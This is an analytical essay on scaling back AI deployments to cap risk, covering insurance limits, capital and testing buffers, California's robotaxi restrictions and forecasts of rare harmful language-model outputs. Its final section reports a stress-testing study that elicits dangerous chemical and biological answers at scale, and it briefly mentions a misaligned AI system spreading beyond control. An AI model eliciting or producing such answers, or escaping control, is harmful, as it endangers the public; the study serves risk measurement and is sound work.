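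The larger problem is estimating p. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and a company whose deployment depends on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. Their caution is justified because the share of use that a developer can keep is α/(Np), which is highly sensitive to errors in p. In the standard example, Np is estimated at 1% and the developer must withdraw 90% of use. If the true risk is ten times lower, no withdrawal is necessary, and if it is ten times higher, the developer must withdraw 99%. A supervisor could follow the worst-case approach from finance and use the highest value of p that it considers plausible, but with estimates this uncertain, that would often mean withdrawing nearly all use.

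In 2025, the European Union introduced a Code of Practice that developers can sign to help them comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the part that applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, set acceptance criteria, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise, they must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". The Code also lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might start with vetted users, without releasing the weights for public download, and admit more users as monitoring results come in.

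So the Code provides for partial withdrawal, but it contains no α. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable but must do so in advance, so that they cannot relax their standards just before a release. They may also express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which cannot be entered into a formula for λ.

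A further obstacle is that signatories must normally define their risk tiers by model capabilities, though they may add risk estimates. Withdrawing use does not change what a model can do, so a model in a dangerous tier stays there even after the developer turns away nine tenths of its users. A criterion based purely on capabilities therefore behaves like a scale-free one and can only have the values 0 and 1.

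Developers' own frameworks have mostly taken the same form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with the safety measures that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those measures in place in time. A deployment pause is λ = 1. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a main section on risk reports and their external review. These reports would be a natural place to publish estimates of p.

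OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer to a numerical threshold, defining severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This specifies the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. Little had changed by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

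Experts from government, industry, academia and civil society suggested a way to combine the two kinds of threshold at a meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025). They favoured quantitative risk tiers that show how much harm to expect from a given level of hazardous capability, with systematic qualitative modelling where the harm can't be quantified. If a tier came with an estimate of p, a supervisor who had chosen α could set a maximum of α/p uses for every model in that tier. Developers and regulators could then restrict a dangerous model by degrees, although the supervisor would still have to divide that number among all the companies that offer such a model.

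## Insurance, reserves and other buffers proposed for AI

If a developer could buy a large enough buffer, it would not need to withdraw any use of its AI system. Calculating what fraction to withdraw therefore makes sense only if no amount of outside capital would make a catastrophic AI risk acceptable. Insurance is the obvious test of this premise, because insurers supply outside capital for other disasters. The premise holds for some AI catastrophes but not others.

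### What private insurers could bear

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. They describe larger harms, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, as "all but uninsurable" by private markets. The group includes insurers, brokers, academics and employees of AI companies. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, so if the estimate is biased, it is probably too optimistic.

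Trout (2025) had already reached a similar figure in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* by looking at existing policies. The largest property and casualty policies, which airlines and nuclear operators buy, pay out at most a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, and Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover in total. The US property and casualty industry has a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, but it backs policies whose combined limits Trout roughly estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. That leaves 2 to 4 cents of surplus for each dollar of cover, which is enough as long as few policyholders make large claims at the same time.

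AI developers cannot count on insurance to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing adds that there may be no single insurer able to cover such an incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Trout and his co-authors think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing.

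AI is hard to insure partly because nobody knows what to charge. Insurers often model total losses as Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N, where N is the random number of events in a period and each Z is the size of one loss. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that an insurer cannot specify the distribution of Z without some idea of what could go wrong, and that many possible AI harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. The capital needed, ρ, is then unknown rather than infinite, although an insurer may refuse cover in either case.

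Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with rare risks they have thought about, such as nuclear accidents. Their ruinous losses came from risks they had not considered, including terrorism on the scale of 9/11. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

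### Why a buffer might fail

The simplest reason is that too little capital exists. Suppose an AI failure would cost $100 billion and the supervisor requires the developer to have funds for all of it. Then ρ is a finite $100 billion, even if no private insurer or group of insurers will provide it, because the definition of ρ allows m, the amount added, to take any value. If the supervisor considers only amounts up to the $20 billion that Trout thinks one company can buy, no permitted m is enough and ρ becomes infinite.

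A shortage of capital leaves room for partial withdrawal when the loss falls in proportion to use, as it might with fraud or bad advice. The available capital K then plays the role of the harm limit, and for a loss of L the developer must withdraw

λ = 1 − K/L.

If insurers can provide $20 billion (K) against a possible loss of $100 billion (L), the cut is 80% of use. If they could provide $50 billion, the cut would be 50%. A proportional cut does not work if a single use could cause the whole $100 billion loss.

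The result also depends on which losses the supervisor counts. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that 9/11 cost about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of that from deaths and destroyed property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers, and insurers made the losses worse by suddenly excluding terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, so flights and construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with around $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years in the same way. If L is $3 trillion, $20 billion of cover supports less than 1% of the original use.

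A buffer can also fail because money does not repair the loss. If a supervisor's criterion limits the number of deaths, D, a payment does not change what the criterion measures. The bad outcome is −D + m × 0, which equals −D for every m, so ρ is infinite, as it was for the bond that paid nothing in the bad state. A different supervisor might reject this reasoning, since courts routinely award damages for deaths. A criterion that treated those damages as full compensation would give a finite ρ even for a pandemic.

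Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Both of Trout's works exclude it, but they argue that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes could make extinction less likely. This seems plausible if insurers insist on better safety practices.

Finally, the catastrophe that causes the losses might also wipe out the capital meant to cover them. Insurers invest their reserves, and Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI companies have produced roughly three quarters of the returns of the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. An AI disaster that caused a stock market crash would hurt even insurers that had never sold an AI policy. If each dollar of reserves is worth r dollars after the disaster, covering a loss of L requires L/r in reserves. A $100 billion loss requires $200 billion when r is 0.5 and $1 trillion when r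 is 0.1. The requirement becomes infinite only if r is zero, which would take something like the collapse of the financial system.

Insurers can also promise the same capital to several customers. An insurer with $20 billion that has sold $20 billion of cover to each of five companies can pay only 20 cents on the dollar if all five claim in full. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists six conditions for a risk to be insurable, including a limit on the largest possible loss and independent losses. A policy limit can cap the insurer's loss, but victims bear whatever exceeds it. Independence is harder to achieve because many businesses build on the same few models. According to Trout's group, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Leung, Zhang and colleagues regard the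 failure of a shared model as the clearest new limit on insurability.

Solvency rules offer limited protection against rare AI catastrophes. Trout explains that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. This is a value-at-risk criterion at the 0.5% level, so an AI catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1% could bankrupt an insurer that had followed the rule exactly.

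### Mutuals, mandates and governments

The usual reply is that private insurance is only the first layer of cover and other institutions can add more. US nuclear power is the most commonly cited precedent. According to Trout et al., under the Price-Anderson Act conventional insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the third layer.

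AI companies could create the middle layer by forming a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues that a mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research, because its members' money would be at stake. These are good reasons to have a mutual, but its capital would be poorly diversified. Trout's group expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every leading developer, so the members might have to pay just when their revenues and share prices were falling.

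Catastrophe bonds avoid part of this problem. Investors put up the money in advance, a trust holds it, and the investors lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The money is available even if an AI company or an insurer fails. However, the bonds are expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

Trout doubts that developers will voluntarily buy enough catastrophe insurance and proposes a mandate. It would apply only to the few most advanced developers and cover specified catastrophes, with coverage limits of at least $2 billion. Developers could not meet it through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. After conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the limit, but doesn't expect the market to supply much more than $500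 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

A $2 billion policy would pay for 2% of a $100 billion disaster. It would also add little to the resources of the largest developers, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Trout's main argument for the mandate is that it would change behaviour, because an insurer with billions at risk has a reason to study the danger and demand precautions.

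Insurance could reduce how much an AI system is used. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to judge how careful a particular AI company is, but expects them to charge more for larger operations and riskier sectors. Suppose a system is used a billion times a year, and each use has a one in 100 billion chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is 20 cents per use, or $200 million a year. If the insurer charges the developer 20 cents per use and the developer passes it on, people will give up the uses that are worth less than that to them, so the system will be partially withdrawn without anyone choosing λ.

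This fails when the harm is much larger than the cover. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the policy still pays at most $20 billion, the expected harm is $10 per use but the insurer's expected payout remains 20 cents, so the developer would pay 2% of what it should. Trout suggests a government could charge premiums for the losses that private insurers cannot cover. For extinction risks, the premiums would simply be a tax on dangerous activity, which the government could spend on safety.

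Government backing is the best answer to a shortage of capital, because a large state can tax and borrow far more than $20 billion. Trout and colleagues add that governments already bear some of the risk, since they cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster. An explicit promise at least lets them demand premiums and safety measures in return. The US terrorism insurance programme illustrates the risk of providing this backing for free. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

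These buffers do not help with harms that money cannot repair, and cheap insurance could make such harms more likely, because every additional use it makes possible is another chance of causing them. Buffers appeal to businesses because they leave deployments at full size. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants insurance to accelerate the use of AI, and Trout's group estimates that a lack of insurance could cost the US about $200 billion in output over a decade.

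### Buffers made of testing and controls

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes buffers of safeguards instead of money. Regulators require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, and tightened these rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta adapts this approach to AI systems developers use internally for research, testing and production. A developer with a riskier system would have to do more testing, commission more independent audits and accept tighter controls on what the system may do.

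The main measure of risk is effective compute-at-risk, a rough indicator of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the effective computation used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act independently to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach (not the intrinsic risk measure), on a scale where the most widely deployed model scores 1.

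Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with C = 3 × 10²⁶. It has broad access to software tools but cannot release code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can also change code that later enters the company's products, so R is 0.15. The central estimate is

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta bases the buffer on these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls in that tier only because of the uncertainty. All the thresholds are illustrative.

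Systems in the strictest tier need at least 1,000 hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access to the model. The developer's own team has spent 1,200 hours, which count as only 360 because the team's independence weight is 0.3. Outside testers bring the total to 588. The agent also scores 0.62 on a test of how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, suspend its access to product code until an independent audit, stop adding users and tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

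The developer could instead reduce the agent's reach before the assessment. ECAR is proportional to R, so with autonomy still at its upper value the agent leaves the strictest tier once the upper estimate of reach falls below

5 × 10²⁵ / (3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85) ≈ 0.196.

That is a cut of about 22% from 0.25. The harm-limit formula gives the same result, since 1 − 5/6.375 ≈ 0.22. The table compares this cut with other steps, assuming full disclosure would confirm Mehta's central values.

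| What the developer does | Upper estimate of ECAR | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Discloses autonomy fully | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Discloses reach fully | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Cuts reach by slightly more than 22% | Just under 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Cuts reach by half | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | No |

The developer is 412 weighted hours short of the strictest tier's 1,000-hour minimum. It could make up the difference with almost 1,400 more hours of work by its own testers, or cut reach by slightly more than 22% so that the minimum no longer applies. A developer could reasonably prefer the cut. But cutting reach would not improve the safety score of 0.62, and Mehta says that poor test results should raise the required buffer in any tier.

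Mehta anticipates that developers might try to avoid the rules by isolating a powerful model completely, which would bring R close to zero. The proposal therefore sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability. If a model is large enough, its ECAR could exceed the threshold even at the minimum R, and the developer would then need the full buffer even if almost nobody could use the model.

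The definition of reach would cause trouble if regulators extended the system to public products, which Mehta describes as a natural second phase. The most widely deployed model has R = 1 by definition. If its developer cut the model's use by a fifth and it remained the most widely deployed, R would still be 1 and the developer would get no credit. If a rival had half as many users as the leader before the cut, its R would rise from 0.5 to 0.625 even though it had changed nothing. Calculating a withdrawn fraction would require measuring reach as an absolute number of users or uses.

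ECAR also contains no probability of harm, so a threshold for it does not limit risk in the sense of α. Mehta acknowledges that the measures are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance. Developers would have an incentive to choose favourable values, as banks have done with their own risk models, so Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits. If banks' buffers fail, central banks can lend in an emergency, but Mehta sees no equivalent for a misaligned AI system that has already spread.

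### Capital and fractions on one curve

Where losses do have a price, a supervisor does not have to choose between a buffer and a withdrawal. For the example position from finance, selling a share λ turns the bad outcome into 150λ − 50, so the cash that the holder still has to add is

m = 50 − 150λ.

This is a straight line from the purely monetary solution (50 in capital and no sale) to the purely intrinsic one (a sale of one third and no capital). Every point on the line is acceptable, so the holder can choose the cheapest.

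Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, measured a similar curve for AI agents that can change databases, pay refunds or book flights. The curve shows the share of an agent's consequential actions that can go ahead at each level of reserve capital. In most settings, Chen gave more serious actions more weight. A 50% share required 289 units of reserve for customer refunds, 576 for retail orders, 1,014 for airline bookings and 6,457 for a database, 22 times the refund figure. The database figure was so high largely because deleting an entire table, which is very hard to undo, required about 6,400 units on its own. In the airline and database settings, the share did not reach 90% at any reserve level Chen tested.

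The withdrawn fraction is the share of an agent's authority that the reserve does not release. A company with 289 units in reserve has to hold back half of the refund agent's authority. Releasing another 40% takes another 578 units, so a company with 867 units still has to hold back a tenth. This curve is not straight, unlike the line for the financial position, because different actions need very different reserves. The 22-fold difference between settings means that a regulator could not set one reserve for all agents and expect it to release a similar share of each agent's actions.

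The database curve stopped short of 90% because Chen's range of reserves went no higher. An average reserve of 9,602 units would have released every action. But if some of an agent's actions could contribute to a harm that money cannot repair, no reserve would be large enough to release them. The curve would then level off below 100%, and the developer would have to withdraw the remaining share of actions.

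## Robotaxi fleets cut back by California regulators

On 18 August 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues safety permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to halve its fleet of about 400 driverless taxis in San Francisco. One of them had collided with a fire truck the night before. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

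### The 50% cut

Fortune reported the cut as an order, but in a statement published by Fox Business, the DMV said it had "requested" the cut. The difference probably mattered little to Cruise, since the DMV also warned that it could suspend or revoke the company's permits.

The Cruise car had entered the intersection on a green light. The fire truck, answering an emergency call, had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, and buildings hid it until it was very close. Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* reports that the car braked but could not avoid the collision, and that its passenger went to hospital with injuries that were not severe.

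Earlier that week, about ten Cruise cars had stopped in a busy street and blocked traffic for 15 minutes because a music festival four miles away had overloaded the mobile network. Another had driven into wet concrete. Lu (2023) reported in *Cruise Agrees to Reduce Driverless Car Fleet in San Francisco After Crash* that city officials had by then documented 55 times when a driverless car stopped abruptly or got in the way of emergency vehicles. Cruise replied that its cars had met emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year. Even if Cruise had been responsible for all 55 incidents in those months, that would be about one for every 3,000 encounters.

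The DMV explained why it wanted a cut, but not why the cut should be 50%. It was investigating "recent concerning incidents", and the cap was to stay until the investigation ended and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions". Its statements to the press gave no crash rate or limit on harm from which to calculate a fraction. The caps appear to be simply half of 100 cars by day and 300 at night, which add up to the 400 that Lu reports. Half is an understandable guess at λ for a regulator that wants to act within a day without closing the service.

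The 50% cut could also have been measured in other ways. The day before the crash, the city had asked the state to pause the expansion of robotaxi services, complaining that there were no limits on area, hours or fleet size. The DMV limited fleet size, with separate caps for day and night. Crashes depend on miles, though, and Cruise could have driven the remaining cars more. The cap also covered only San Francisco. Cruise had another 200 cars in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, so it withdrew about a third of its total fleet.

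Nobody outside Cruise can tell whether the cut reduced the rate or even the number of incidents by much. The best public count is in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It uses the crash reports that US law requires from operators of automated cars to count the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Cruise's driverless cars had 3 of these crashes in 2022 and 38 in 2023, but the study does not separate the months of 2023 before the cut from those after it. Cruise also did not publish its mileage, and without mileage it is impossible to know how common a company's crashes are (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). General Motors' chief executive told investors in October 2023 that Cruise's cars had far fewer collisions than human drivers, but outsiders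 could not check this.

### The suspension in October

On 2 October, about six weeks after the cut, another vehicle hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of it hit her and got its own location wrong, so it kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop (report summarised in Carrier Management, 2024).

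The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its order said that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging (California DMV, 2023). The video that DMV officials saw the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the entire video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found failures of judgment and a troubled relationship with officials, but no intentional deceit (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

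The DMV asked for the August cut after a collision with a fire truck and a series of blocked streets. The cut did not fix the fault in how a car behaved with a person underneath it. It could only make such an accident less likely, because fewer cars were on the road. If the full fleet had a 50% chance of an accident like this in some period, half the fleet would have a chance of 1 − √0.5, or about 29%.

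In October the DMV considered whether the cars were safe to drive on public roads at all, rather than asking for a larger cut to the fleet. That criterion does not depend on scale, so its result is all-or-nothing, and a fleet of ten would have failed as surely as a fleet of 400. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Unlike cutting the fleet, adding a safety driver lowers the risk per mile.

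To choose what fraction of a fleet to allow, a regulator needs an estimate of the risk per mile, and much of the evidence for that estimate comes from the company. Once the DMV believed that Cruise had not shown it video of the most important part of an accident, the agency had little basis for choosing a fraction.

### A fraction from a crash rate

Despite this history, robotaxis are about as good a case for a withdrawn fraction as AI offers. Crashes happen often enough to count, each one harms a few people at most, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the miles driven. If a fleet has c injury crashes per million miles and drives M million miles a year, and the harm limit is H injury crashes a year, the earlier formula for a harm limit becomes

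λ = 1 − H/(cM).

A hypothetical fleet that drives 10 million miles a year, with 3 injury crashes per million miles, should have about 30 injury crashes a year. If the limit is 15, the company must withdraw 1 − 15/30, or 50%, of the fleet. A 50% cut is correct only if the expected harm is twice the limit. The DMV may have believed that Cruise's expected harm was about twice some limit, but it never said so.

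For some fleets, c is now well known. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage and crash data. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 in total. If crashes are independent, a count of 180 gives the rate to within about 15%. In the illustrative example, an error of that size would put the correct cut between 41% and 57%. A regulator can tolerate that range, which is far narrower than any available for catastrophic risks, where estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

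### Removing freeways instead of cars

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, there were no collisions or injuries in the construction closure. From 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state but did not change the size of the fleet.

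The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made corrections, but the incursions continued. The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

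In the formulas, this is a separate λ for each kind of use, equal to 1 on freeways and 0 on city streets. The freeway ban suits the hazard much better than a cut to the whole fleet. If freeways account for 5% of Waymo's miles (again an illustrative figure) and all of the dangerous incursions, the ban prevents every incursion by removing 5% of the miles, whereas halving the fleet would leave half of the incursions.

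The DMV could do this because the danger was limited to freeways, and a company can keep its cars off them. Cruise's fault in October 2023 could not be avoided by restricting where the cars drove within a city, since a pedestrian can end up under a car on almost any city street. Most dangerous uses of a chatbot are probably closer to the Cruise case, because they are hard to distinguish from other uses.

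### When the replacement is more dangerous

Many people who cannot get a robotaxi will travel in a car with a human driver instead. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). At those rates, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If a regulator cut the fleet so that human drivers covered half of that distance, the total would rise to 59, with 50 from human drivers and 9 from the remaining robotaxis.

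For any withdrawn fraction λ, the total is

18(1−λ) + 100λ = 18 + 82λ.

Each car the regulator removes raises the total. If the limit were 15, the fleet would exceed it at 18, and no withdrawal could bring the total down. The equivalent in finance would be selling a risky position to buy an eligible asset that is even riskier.

Withdrawal can still reduce harm if more than 82% of the withdrawn miles are no longer driven, because riders stay at home, walk or take a bus that was running anyway. If a share f of the withdrawn miles moves to human drivers and nobody drives the rest, total harm falls only when 100f is below 18.

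Waymo has an obvious interest in the 82% figure, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS used a different method to study about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Their study is only partly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo, and it includes only 14 injury crashes.

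The advantage also varied a lot between cities. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. At the San Francisco rate, Waymo would have 65 crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. If human drivers took over half of that distance, the total would rise to about 83. Withdrawal would still add crashes, but far fewer than it would if Waymo's advantage were larger.

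The figure of 59 is rough for other reasons too. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, while the driver who replaces a robotaxi may be a professional. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, who may well be the most common replacement.

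None of this contradicts the DMV's freeway ban, because both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistical result. It is therefore unknown whether human drivers on those roads are safer than the robotaxis they replaced. Without Cruise's mileage, it is also unknown whether halving its fleet made San Francisco's streets safer or more dangerous.

### Harms too rare to count

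Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers works well for injuries, but Waymo does not do it for fatal crashes because even 271 million miles provide too little data for a significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would be about six over the distance Waymo has driven. With so few expected, chance could easily hide a moderate difference in either direction.

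The California DMV could ask for a cut to a robotaxi fleet, watch the incidents and change its mind within weeks. This approach fails for catastrophes. Suppose each use of an AI system has a one in 100 billion chance of causing one. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is no higher than that, a regulator would need to see about 300 billion uses without a catastrophe, which would take 300 years at a billion uses a year. A regulator who halved the system's use would almost certainly see no catastrophe the next year, but that would almost certainly have been true without the cut too.

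Crash rates also mostly reflect cars that fail one at a time. The ten Cruise cars that blocked a street for 15 minutes in August 2023 failed together because they all depended on the same mobile network. A faulty software update could make every car in a fleet fail at once, at speed, and data on separate crashes over millions of miles could not be used to estimate how likely that is. Halving the fleet would halve the number of cars in such an accident but leave it about as likely as before. If a single copy of an AI system could cause the whole catastrophe, halving the number of copies would not reduce the size of the harm either.

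## Experiments on rare harmful outputs as query volume grows

A language model may give millions of harmless answers before a dangerous one, so a safety test, which may contain only a thousand queries, can miss dangerous answers that appear once the public sends billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studied how such answers appear as the number of queries grows, with the aim of warning developers before a release. The results also indicate how much risk a developer removes by answering fewer queries.

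### A small test and a larger deployment

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that an answer to a given query shows a particular harmful behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Even if every answer in a test was harmless, these probabilities measure how close the model came to failing.

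In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They had also measured those, so they could check each forecast.

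They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1−p_1)(1−p_2)…(1−p_n).

Suppose one query in a set of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 20% and the other 999 have 0.1% each. The worst-query risk is 20%, the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 10% is one in 1,000, and the aggregate risk is about 71%. Without the worst query, the aggregate risk would still be 63%. Jones and colleagues likewise found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was especially dangerous.

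### Why the worst query follows a power law

The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution here. They argue that searching many queries for the worst one is a kind of optimisation, like training, where a model's error falls as a power of the computation used. This analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel distribution, but it does not prove that the distribution applies.

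They first convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread s, the probability that a query scores above ψ is

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/s)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/s).

The approximation works for high scores because 1 − e^(−x) is close to x when x is small. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line, aψ + b, with a = −1/s and b = μ/s. Now let ψ be the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. Then

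log(1/n) = aψ + b,

and solving for ψ gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a = s log n + μ. By the definition of the score, −log p = e^(−ψ), so

−log p = e^(−μ) × n^(−s).

So the negative logarithm of the worst-query probability falls as a power of the number of queries, n. The researchers forecast by fitting the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extending it to larger n.

### What a cut does to each measure

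Suppose the worst of a million queries has an elicitation probability of 10%, and a developer withdraws queries at random. If s = 0.1, for illustration, withdrawing 90% of queries would reduce the worst-query risk only to about 5.5%. Reducing it to 1% would require withdrawing 99.9% of queries, because the negative logarithm of 1% is twice that of 10%, and doubling it requires the number of queries, n, to fall by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

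The risk falls slowly here because the worst query is already quite dangerous. With the same s, a worst-query risk of one in a million would fall to about one in 36 million after a 90% withdrawal.

Random withdrawal does not change the behaviour frequency, because it removes dangerous and harmless queries in the same proportion. A rule that at most one query in a million may have an elicitation probability above 50% applies regardless of the number of queries, like the aviation rule on failures per flight-hour.

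The aggregate risk responds best to scaling back, but only once it is well below 100%. If p is now the average elicitation probability of the queries that users send, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is 1 − (1−p)^n, the earlier formula for independent uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. They approximate the daily chance of at least one harmful answer as 1, which is the expected number of harmful answers, whereas the formula gives a chance of 63%.

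| Queries per day | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

At 10 million queries a day, the chance of a harmful output is so close to 100% that withdrawing 90% of the queries still leaves a 63% chance. At the lower volumes in the table, the chance falls almost in proportion to use. A developer that starts at a million queries a day and must keep the daily chance at 1% can answer only about 10,000, so it has to withdraw 99%. If the 1% limit covered a whole year, the developer could answer only about 28 queries a day.

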